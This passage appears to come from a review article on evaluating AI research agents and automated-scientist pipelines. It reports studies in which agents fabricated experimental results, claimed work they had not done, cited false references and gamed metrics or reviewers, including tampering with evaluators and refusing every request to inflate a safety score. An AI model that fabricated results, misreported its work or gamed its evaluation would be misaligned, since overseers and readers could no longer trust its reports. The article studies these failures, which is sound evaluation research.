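Size alone proves little, however. A 1,000-bit password has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, and guessing it is not research. The space has to contain different kinds of solutions, and agents have to be able to find them. On the second point the evidence is mixed:

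- The MLGym agents of 2025 mostly stayed with hyperparameters.
- *FML-bench* (2025), which sets eight fundamental machine-learning problems, found that agents that explored more broadly did better, so how an agent uses its freedom matters.
- In *FrontierCS 2*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, where passing means beating the paper's original code.
- Owen and Bye report much weaker results on InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

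The last two results are not directly comparable. *FrontierCS 2* covers 13 areas, including databases and high-performance computing, where there may be many ways to make a program faster. The early results from InnovationEval concern a single technique. Still, the success rate in *FrontierCS 2* suggests that agents working on fixed metrics can do more than tune hyperparameters.

Another reply is that, although each task is closed, a generator can supply new ones indefinitely. An agent that keeps getting new problems might keep developing, as a scientist does over a career. Cai and colleagues had a language model write tasks for this kind of training, while DiscoGen assembles them from parts.

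### How DiscoGen generates tasks

Goldie and colleagues start from 14 areas of machine learning, such as image classification, language modelling and several kinds of reinforcement learning. For each area they wrote a working codebase and split the algorithm into modules. In reinforcement learning, for instance, these include the network, the optimizer and the loss function, which is the quantity the learner tries to minimise. The configuration file then sets:

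- the area
- which modules the agent may change
- the datasets for developing the algorithm
- the datasets for testing it
- a variant of the codebase, where the area has more than one
- the goal, which can be performance, speed or low energy use
- whether the editable modules start empty or with standard code

In one example from DiscoGen, the agent must write a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. Both modules start empty except for their required inputs and outputs. The agent may experiment on Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and on the Atari game Freeway. Afterwards, DiscoGen uses the agent's code to train new learners on two other problems, Pusher and Craftax, and scores them. The agent never learns which problems these are. It could edit other files while it works, but DiscoGen restores them before the test, so tampering with them doesn't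 help.

In MLGym, the agent improves a classifier for CIFAR-10 and the evaluator tests it on CIFAR-10. That may be all a user wants, if the user only cares about those images. Goldie and colleagues, who include Nathani and several others from the MLGym team, want algorithms that work on problems they were not developed for. This requires separate tests at three levels:

| What improves | What it learns from | What tests it |
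|---|---|---|
| A model, such as an image classifier | A dataset's training examples | The same dataset's test examples |
| An algorithm, such as a loss function | Development datasets, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | A hidden dataset, such as CIFAR-100 |
| The agent | Tasks from DiscoGen | DiscoBench, a fixed set of tasks |

DiscoGen creates the code for the hidden datasets only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find it by searching the files. The datasets are often public, and a language model may know them from its training, but the agent doesn't know which of them will appear in the test.

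### Counting the tasks

DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion tasks. For an area with *m* modules, *d* datasets and *b* codebase variants, the number is

*N* = 2 · 3 · *b* · (2^*m* − 1) · (3^*d* − 2^(*d*+1) + 1).

The 2 and the 3 stand for the two ways to start and the three goals. Each module is editable or fixed, which gives 2^*m* combinations, minus the one in which the agent may edit nothing. Each dataset serves for development, for testing or not at all, which gives 3^*d* combinations. The last bracket removes those without a development dataset or without a test dataset. There are 2^*d* of each, and the 1 adds back the combination with neither, which is otherwise subtracted twice. Predicting greenhouse gases, with two modules, four datasets and one variant, has 2 · 3 · 1 · 3 · 50 = 900 tasks.

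Each extra dataset nearly triples the number of tasks in an area, so the areas with the most datasets dominate the total. Reinforcement learning with several cooperating or competing learners has 17 datasets and accounts for 98% of the 99 billion tasks, while the median area has about 60,000. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an area first and then a task within it.

Many of these tasks must be very similar, since two of them may differ only in whether one dataset is used for development or left out. But Goldie and colleagues offer some evidence of variety. They compared how agents ranked on different DiscoBench tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same ranking every time. This is a coarse measure because they had only three language models to rank.

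### What freedom costs

DiscoBench has one task for each module in each area, plus one task per area that requires the agent to write all the modules. All three models ran in MLGym's scaffold. Success here means only that the agent produced a valid solution. The last column gives Elo ratings, which turn pairwise wins and losses into a single number.

| | Success, one module | Success, all modules | Rating on hidden datasets |
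|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | – | – | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 928 |

Goldie and colleagues also tested all 63 combinations of editable modules, out of six, in one area of reinforcement learning. Every model's success rate fell as the number of editable modules rose. Many failures were syntax errors. In others, the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the development data, so its code broke on a different dataset.

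On the usual Elo scale, the standard algorithms' 146-point lead over DeepSeek means they would win about 70% of comparisons. Failed runs don't explain the gap, because they didn't count against the models in comparisons with the baseline. The agents could have written the standard algorithms from memory and matched their performance. All three models are open, and stronger commercial ones would probably fail less often.

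The starting code also affected the results. In a smaller experiment with DeepSeek, 92.4% of runs succeeded when the modules started with standard code, compared with 75.4% when they started empty. But with standard code, the new algorithms often stayed close to the original. Gym designers may therefore have to accept more failed runs if they want agents to try something different.

### Does a generator make research open-ended?

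More tasks do seem to make better agents. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite DeepSeek's instructions 30 times, using the results from generated tasks. They compared instructions developed on a single task with instructions developed on 5, 10 or 30 tasks:

| Tasks used | Rating, familiar areas | Rating, new areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
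| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

These ratings come from hidden datasets. In familiar areas, the improvement from 1 to 30 tasks is clearly larger than the uncertainty. In new areas it is smaller and the confidence intervals overlap, though the order is the same. The development datasets showed no such pattern, so a test without hidden datasets would have missed the effect. The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, and nobody knows yet whether training a model's weights on these tasks would work as well.

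This is a good reason to use a generator, but it doesn't answer the objection about who chooses the question, because DiscoGen recombines modules and datasets that people selected. The list of parts is finite, and an observer who knew them all would find little surprising in the 99-billionth task. The stream of tasks is therefore not open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, although the algorithms that agents write for the tasks could be. Goldie and colleagues claim only that DiscoGen helps to enable open-ended learning. People still have to add new areas by adapting existing codebases.

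Goldie and colleagues see these limits as a safety advantage, because an agent that may only change certain files in a problem chosen by people has less opportunity to do harm than one that chooses its own problems. They would rather have agents that are superhuman at designing algorithms than agents with poorly understood general abilities. But an agent trained to design better algorithms might also become more capable in other ways, and DiscoGen's restrictions apply only while the agent works inside it.

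### FrontierML

FrontierML leaves more of the measurement to the agent. Synthetic Sciences, which is backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, presented it on November 19, 2026. Its 25 machine-learning problems cover topics such as reinforcement learning, self-distillation (in which a model learns from its own output) and training language models without backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change.

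The agent has 12 hours in Lab0, the company's virtual laboratory, with H100 GPUs, tools for generating synthetic data, and collections of papers and datasets. It has no direct access to the final scoring criteria. It must work out how to measure progress, run experiments, and judge how much to trust the results. At the end, a hidden evaluation scores the model or method it produces.

An agent might have to train a language model without backpropagation. In autoresearch, it would receive a loss after every run and keep the changes that lowered it. In FrontierML, it has to decide whether to measure loss, speed or stability, on which data, and with how many repeats. If it picks a measure that is easy to improve but has little to do with the hidden one, it can spend 12 hours improving the wrong thing. Human researchers run the same risk. Synthetic Sciences calls these decisions a fundamental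 part of empirical research, and gyms that return a score on demand don't test them.

Radar Digital reports that five models took part and that none reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a normalised average of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These are recent and very capable models, so outdated technology doesn't explain the result. Whether 0.523 is about half of what a human expert would achieve depends on what the ends of the scale represent.

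A low score can also have several causes. The agent may have had poor ideas, measured good ideas poorly, or chosen a sensible measure that differed from the hidden one. Researchers could separate these causes by giving some agents the hidden metric and comparing the results. If the scores rose sharply, measurement would be the main weakness. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with complete records of what the agents did, so others can at least check which measures the agents chose.

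FrontierML still has a fixed metric, which the agent can't see. An agent that switched to a more interesting question halfway through would probably lose points. Removing the hidden evaluation would let the agent switch without losing points, but then a person or another model would have to judge whether the new question was worth asking.

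## Pipelines that carry research through to a paper

An automated-scientist pipeline makes most of the choices that a gym's designers make in advance. It starts from a broad topic, picks an idea, runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a paper. The experiments still produce metrics such as accuracy or loss, but these can't score the whole project. A low loss doesn't show whether the question was worth asking or whether the paper describes the experiment correctly, and a study can be useful even if its new method fails. Pipeline developers therefore mostly rely on reviews by people or language models instead of an evaluator like a gym's.

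### The AI Scientist in 2024

The best-known pipeline is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described the first version, which depends on templates that people write. A template holds the code for a small experiment, such as training a small transformer on the works of Shakespeare, plus some plotting code and the outline of a paper. The system then goes through four steps:

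1. A language model proposes ideas and rates each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in a row, revising the plan after each result. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider gets up to four attempts to fix it.
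3. Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes and figures, and the system searches for references.
4. GPT-4o reviews the text of the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The final verdict combines five separate reviews.

In principle, the reviews go back into the archive of ideas and act as a kind of reward by influencing what the system proposes next. In the published experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for reviews so that they could run many projects in parallel, and the reviewer only graded finished papers.

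With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a template for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, 38 of 51 ideas became complete papers. The batch cost about $250. The automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 3.82. The highest score was 6, roughly what human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper.

One of these papers split a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. On one dataset, the error fell from 0.989 to 0.862. On another, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a 3.3% improvement. A gym's evaluator would have recorded a worse score. The paper also named the wrong type of GPU, and because of a coding error, one branch never received the enlarged input that the paper described. The automated reviewer rejected the paper, but mainly for its simple datasets, heavy computation and lack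 of theory. It asked for more detail about the part of the network that contained the coding error, but didn't identify the error.

### The template-free version

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the templates, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described both versions. The newer system writes a proposal similar to a paper's abstract, then writes all the code itself. Its experiments go through four stages: a working prototype, hyperparameter tuning, the main experiments and ablations.

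Each stage is a tree search in which each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, which may run for up to an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy. The system then develops several nodes in parallel. It picks a buggy node to repair with a set probability, and otherwise picks a working node to improve. At the end of a stage, a language model selects the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

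The design borrows from AIDE, an agent for machine-learning engineering in which every node has a single score, such as validation accuracy, and the scores determine which node to develop next. In The AI Scientist, GPT-4o makes that choice after looking at the metrics, the training curves and the plots:

| Decision | With a template | Without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Which ideas to pursue | The model's own ratings and a literature search | A literature search while writing the proposal |
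| Which experiment to build on | The next one in a sequence, revised after each result | GPT-4o's choice, based partly on metrics |
| Which result to take to the next stage | – | A language model's choice |
| How good the paper is | An automated reviewer's score | An automated reviewer's score |

So neither version selects anything by the experiment metric alone. This makes sense for a system that chooses its own questions, because nobody knows beforehand which number will matter. But it also lets a run win partly because its plots look good.

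### Three papers at a workshop

The team sent three papers from the template-free system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative and unexpected results. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. Only one of the three papers passed review, with scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the team then withdrew it, as it had promised.

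The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will get in 97% of the time. One acceptance in three submissions shows that the system can produce a paper of ordinary workshop quality, which was new at the time, but it is not evidence of anything better. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

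People also helped to choose the papers. The team picked three of about 40 ideas the system had generated, ran each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each, unedited. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, and their experiment doesn't show how often it would.

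The successful paper tested a training penalty that was supposed to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't help. A gym that rewarded accuracy would have given this work no reward, but the workshop was looking for negative results. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, however, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which makes the results much less reliable. The workshop's reviewers criticised the thin motivation, the artificial data and the use of only one architecture, but didn't mention the overlap. A gym with a fixed and properly separated test set would have prevented that overlap.

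### Reviewer scores as a reward

The 2026 version of the automated reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini. Lu and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its *balanced accuracy* was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers: the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The two kinds of reviewer reach the same average through opposite errors:

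| | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

The human figures come from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, so the comparison is only approximate. The difference still matters a good deal when the reviewer's judgment is used as a reward, because the agent can exploit a reviewer that accepts bad papers, while one that rejects good papers wastes some useful examples.

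*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a 2026 survey of automated reviewing, describes CycleResearcher, which trains one model to imitate human review scores and uses that model's scores to reward a second model that writes papers. A gym bases the reward on running the agent's solution, whereas here the reward comes from a model that reads the paper. The agent can raise its reward by doing a better experiment or by describing the same experiment more attractively, and improving the description takes far less work.

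A reward that perfectly imitated human reviewers would still be noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two NeurIPS committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

Lu and colleagues also used their automated reviewer to measure progress. It gave higher scores to papers by newer models and to papers that drew on more experiments. A reviewer that sees only the paper can't distinguish better research from better writing, though the research may well have improved.

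### Papers with made-up results

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) mainly finds a gap between agents' writing and their research. Its 201 open-ended research tasks are based on descriptions of machine-learning workshops. For each task, an agent finds an idea, develops it into a proposal, runs experiments and writes a paper. The benchmark can score each step or the finished paper, using MLR-Judge, which averages ratings from two language models.

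The agents did well when they only had to write. Across all 201 tasks, the ideas of six models received average scores between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10. On ten of the tasks, three models produced complete papers, with Anthropic's Claude Code running the experiments. Those papers scored about 7 for novelty, but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness and 3.8 to 4.7 overall.

The soundness scores were low because, in 8 of 10 tasks, Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments. When its code failed to run, it tended to simulate plausible results and continue, even when explicitly told not to make anything up. The often-quoted figure of 80% is correct, but it comes from ten tasks and one agent, using the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

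Human reviewers caught some of the false results because the numbers looked odd. One noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65 on a task where it should have scored about 0.5. MLR-Judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more false results than the human reviewers did.

Chen and colleagues suggest using MLR-Judge as a training signal, partly because its scores differed from human experts' scores about as much as the experts' scores differed from each other. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two gaps, but with few papers and ten experts, such a test could easily miss a real difference. Agreeing with people is also a low standard if they miss many of the false results.

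### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Its system, ResearchArena, gives ordinary coding agents short guidelines and lets them carry out a whole project. Three agents each worked on 13 computer-science topics three times, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

The team first used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between its averages for rejected and accepted human papers at ICLR 2025 (5.34 and 5.59). This is weak evidence of quality because those two averages are only 0.25 points apart, compared with 1.52 when human reviewers scored the same papers. Given the spread of the automated scores, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the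 time. When the team treated the reviews as accept-or-reject decisions, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, the same rate as The AI Scientist's reviewer.

Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. The researchers also checked each project by hand for integrity and rigour:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
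|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared once reviewers could see the files. Codex reported its work far more faithfully, but it often ran small pilot studies that couldn't establish much. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and sometimes reported comparisons it never ran. More powerful GPUs did not improve Codex's papers, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the main problem. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

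Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers rather than access to the files. The human papers also had no comparable review with code. The manual checks depend less on how strict a reviewer is, because they compare the numbers in a paper with the recorded results. They are the study's best evidence that a reviewer who sees only the paper should not be the sole judge.

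### Ideas before and after execution

Reviewing ideas before anyone has tested them is even riskier. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language-model agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether those ideas led to better research.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea within a topic that the person had chosen. There were 19 human ideas and 24 from the AI, all about ways to prompt language models. The researchers didn't know where their idea came from. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The average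 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every measure but ended behind on all of them. Their overall rating fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and the difference between the drops is statistically significant on all four measures. The final lead of the human ideas is less certain. It is significant on three of the four measures if every review counts as independent, but reviews of the same project are not really independent, and the lead is not significant when each project's reviews are averaged.

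Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the methods would work. With results, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. Six AI ideas had originally included evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion. The two groups also did not differ much in how faithfully people carried out the ideas or in the quality of the code.

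The study covers one kind of research and an AI model from 2024, and newer models may be better at predicting what will work. But it shows that rewarding untested ideas generally risks teaching the agent to propose what sounds effective. Si and colleagues suggested automating the execution of ideas and using the results as a reward. The Stanford group later did this in the experiments that ended in diversity collapse.

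### Combining experiments and reviews

An agent can't easily improve its score on an experiment metric through persuasive writing, because the evaluator runs the code and ignores what the agent writes about it. But the metric covers only what someone decided to measure. A reviewer can consider the research question, the design and the conclusions, but may be too easily impressed by a paper that looks like good research.

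Giving an agent reviews of its work is not enough to improve it. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents were instructed to get AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. If such reviews had determined the reward, adding caveats might even have increased it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that both of their automated reviewing methods counted honesty about negative results as a strength,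 which human reviewers would not.

A more promising approach is to check the paper against the experiments. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which compares a paper's claims with the code and then runs the code to collect further evidence. This can expose a result that the agent never produced, if the necessary files exist. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds or records of their runs. The survey also recommends that the model that makes a claim not be the only one to approve it.

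*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that rerunning a computation can't show whether it was the right one to run. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) therefore proposes that machines check the files and the links between claims and evidence, so that human reviewers can spend their time on significance, novelty and taste.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, obtained much of that human judgement in advance. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful one would have to establish. About half of the problems have no single metric to improve. One of these is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. A language model checks the agent's paper, code and logs against a list of specific questions. To pass, the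 work must be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions, which the agent can read in full before it starts.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed. The honesty check alone ruled out 114, most often because a paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. The check is strict, since a paper fails if it fails one question. But the problem persists in recent models. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own papers too leniently.

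Lee and colleagues hope that developers will use these problems to train better agents. At present, all 135 papers would earn zero if agents were rewarded only for passing everything, so the agents would learn nothing. If agents got partial credit for each condition met, they might collect the easy points and still invent their results. Developers could avoid this by giving no credit to papers that fail the honesty check. They would still need a scientist to set the conditions for each new problem, which is much slower than generating training tasks automatically.

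## Whether a higher score is a real improvement

Even a correctly computed score can rise without any lasting gain, in four ways:

| Cause | What happened | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky noise | The run happened to get a favourable random seed | Running the same code with new seeds |
| Overfitting to the test set | The agent kept whatever suited these particular test examples | New examples from the same source |
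| Metric gaming | The agent raised the number without doing the intended work | Reading the method and the code |
| Narrow gain | The method works, but only on this model, dataset or scale | Trying other models, data and scales |

A check for one cause of a higher score can easily miss another. For example, rerunning an experiment with a new seed can show whether the score was luck, but a solution that games the metric will usually score just as well again.

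### The best of 100 equal runs

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that do nothing and trains a model once with each. The scores still differ because the random seeds differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average be about

μ + 2.5σ.

In the five-minute training runs that Zanolini and Le measured, σ was 0.038 bits per byte, so the best of 100 useless edits would look like an improvement of about 2.5σ, or 0.095 bits per byte. This multiplier grows slowly with the number of runs, from 1.0 for four runs to 1.8 for 16 and 3.9 for 10,000.

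In practice some edits do help, and the best score reflects both quality and luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation *s*, and the noise that differs between candidates has a standard deviation *e*, the real share is on average

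*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If the true effects of the edits vary as much as the noise does, half of the lead is real, but if they vary only a third as much, a tenth of it is. Most remaining improvements are small late in a search, so the real share of the lead tends to fall when the recorded score is highest.

### Luck in a keep-or-discard loop

A loop that keeps every edit that beats the best score so far will record noise as steady progress. Given 100 useless edits, it will on average accept about four and end with a score about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise too high. A later edit that really improves the score by one standard deviation then needs a lucky run to beat that score, so it has only about a 7% chance of being accepted.

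The loop can instead retest the current version each time it tests a new one. This removes the inflated standard, but the loop then accepts a useless edit half the time. It even accepts an edit that makes the program worse by one standard deviation of the comparison's noise 16% of the time, and those accepted edits appear, on average, to improve the score by half a standard deviation. A program can therefore get steadily worse while every accepted edit appears to improve it.

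Hu and Tang tested how large these effects are in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The noise in these loops comes mainly from the choice of test questions rather than from random seeds, but the arithmetic is the same. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on those 600 when it used 16 questions for selection, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256.

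The loops also overstated their gains when the starting instructions were already good. The table shows average gains in percentage points from such a start for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model:

| Task | Selection questions | Gain the loop reported | Gain on the 600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Classifying questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Classifying bank customers' requests | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
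| Classifying bank customers' requests | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Each row averages only four runs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the large improvements reported for the loops with 16 questions probably weren't real.

Hu and Tang tried several rules that demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit, and none reliably beat simple keep-or-discard over a whole run. On the question-classification task, using a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement. The current version's lucky score may already act as a high threshold, so adding another mostly blocks good edits.

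A better way to measure the improvement is to rerun the winner with new seeds after choosing it, and ignore the score that won. The average of *m* new runs is unbiased, with a standard deviation of σ/√*m*. But the winner may also have scored well because the test questions happened to suit it. New seeds don't correct for that, so the researcher also needs a test set that wasn't used in the search. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search hadn't used, the bias in the reported gain disappeared on average. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains.

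Confirmation tests are also less reliable if an agent can keep trying. Prime Intellect's rule for speedrun records leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 10%.

### Does a test set wear out?

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about reusing test sets. If people change a model after seeing its test score, the model depends on the test examples, and its score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance on new ones. The competition site Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test set during a contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, describes complaints from Kaggle entrants that some of the public scores shown during contests were inflated by this kind of reuse.

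According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team in a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final one.

Larger studies are more reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to test their models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling the images as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

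At first this looks like severe overfitting. But later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test images, lost less than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. For example, the best model beat an older network called VGG by 5.4 points on the old images and by 10.6 on the new. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost reproduce the old accuracies by choosing the easiest ones.

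*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had obvious faults, such as a public test set of only 90 examples or data from seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

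The size of the test set explains much of the difference between these results and the loops with 16 questions. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points on a test set of 100 examples and 0.4 points on one of 10,000. The best of 100 equally good and independent classifiers would score about 10 points above its true accuracy on the small set and about 1 point above it on the large one. The most popular contest that Roelofs and colleagues studied had more than 35,000 entries, but its public test set had about 249,000 examples.

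Agents could still overfit more than people do. They can work without breaks and adapt to every score they receive, which causes more overfitting than picking the best of many independent attempts. MLGym's `validate` command gives them the test score whenever they run it. But on a task like CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, past human research suggests that most large gains carry over to new images of the same kind.

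A gain on new images of the same kind may still disappear on other tasks. In the autoresearch loops that He and colleagues studied, more than half of the gain did not carry over to related benchmarks. Karpathy's changes, however, also sped up the training of a larger model.

### Ways to game a metric

An agent games a metric when it raises the score by means that don't achieve what the score was meant to measure. The main kinds are:

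- tampering with the evaluator, the data or the records
- obtaining hidden answers
- using a pattern in the data that makes the intended method unnecessary
- repeating an unchanged experiment until it gets a lucky score
- improving the measured quality at the expense of an unmeasured one
- misdescribing the method to whoever has to approve it

A frozen evaluator mainly prevents tampering, so an agent can still raise its score by sacrificing something the evaluator doesn't measure. For example, a chatbot can avoid giving harmful answers on a safety benchmark by refusing every request. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents train a model to resist harmful requests and checked separately whether it still answered harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check scored higher on safety than those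 that passed, closing 80% of the gap to a perfect score compared with 29%.

Gaming can be deliberate or accidental. For example, an agent may train a model on a biased dataset without detecting that the model has learned the bias. The score is equally unreliable either way, but whether the gaming was deliberate matters a good deal for how far people can trust the agent.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

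In April 2026, Anthropic published the best-known test of whether agents' gains on a research metric last. The research problem was how to train a strong model with help from only a weaker one. Anthropic uses it as a small-scale version of the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak teacher with half a billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student has to learn from those labels. The metric is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

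PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same student after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60%, the ceiling was 80% and the student reached 75%, the PGR would be 0.75. At 0, the student is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel. Each had its own computing environment, access to a shared forum for findings and a remote scoring service, and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

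The different starting directions helped. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly about having the student learn from its own predictions, though they still reached almost three times the human result. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps made them perform worse.

One of the more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It combines the label with the student's initial guess, trains the student on the corrected labels, and uses the improved student to correct the labels again. This is a real approach to the problem, and people can understand it.

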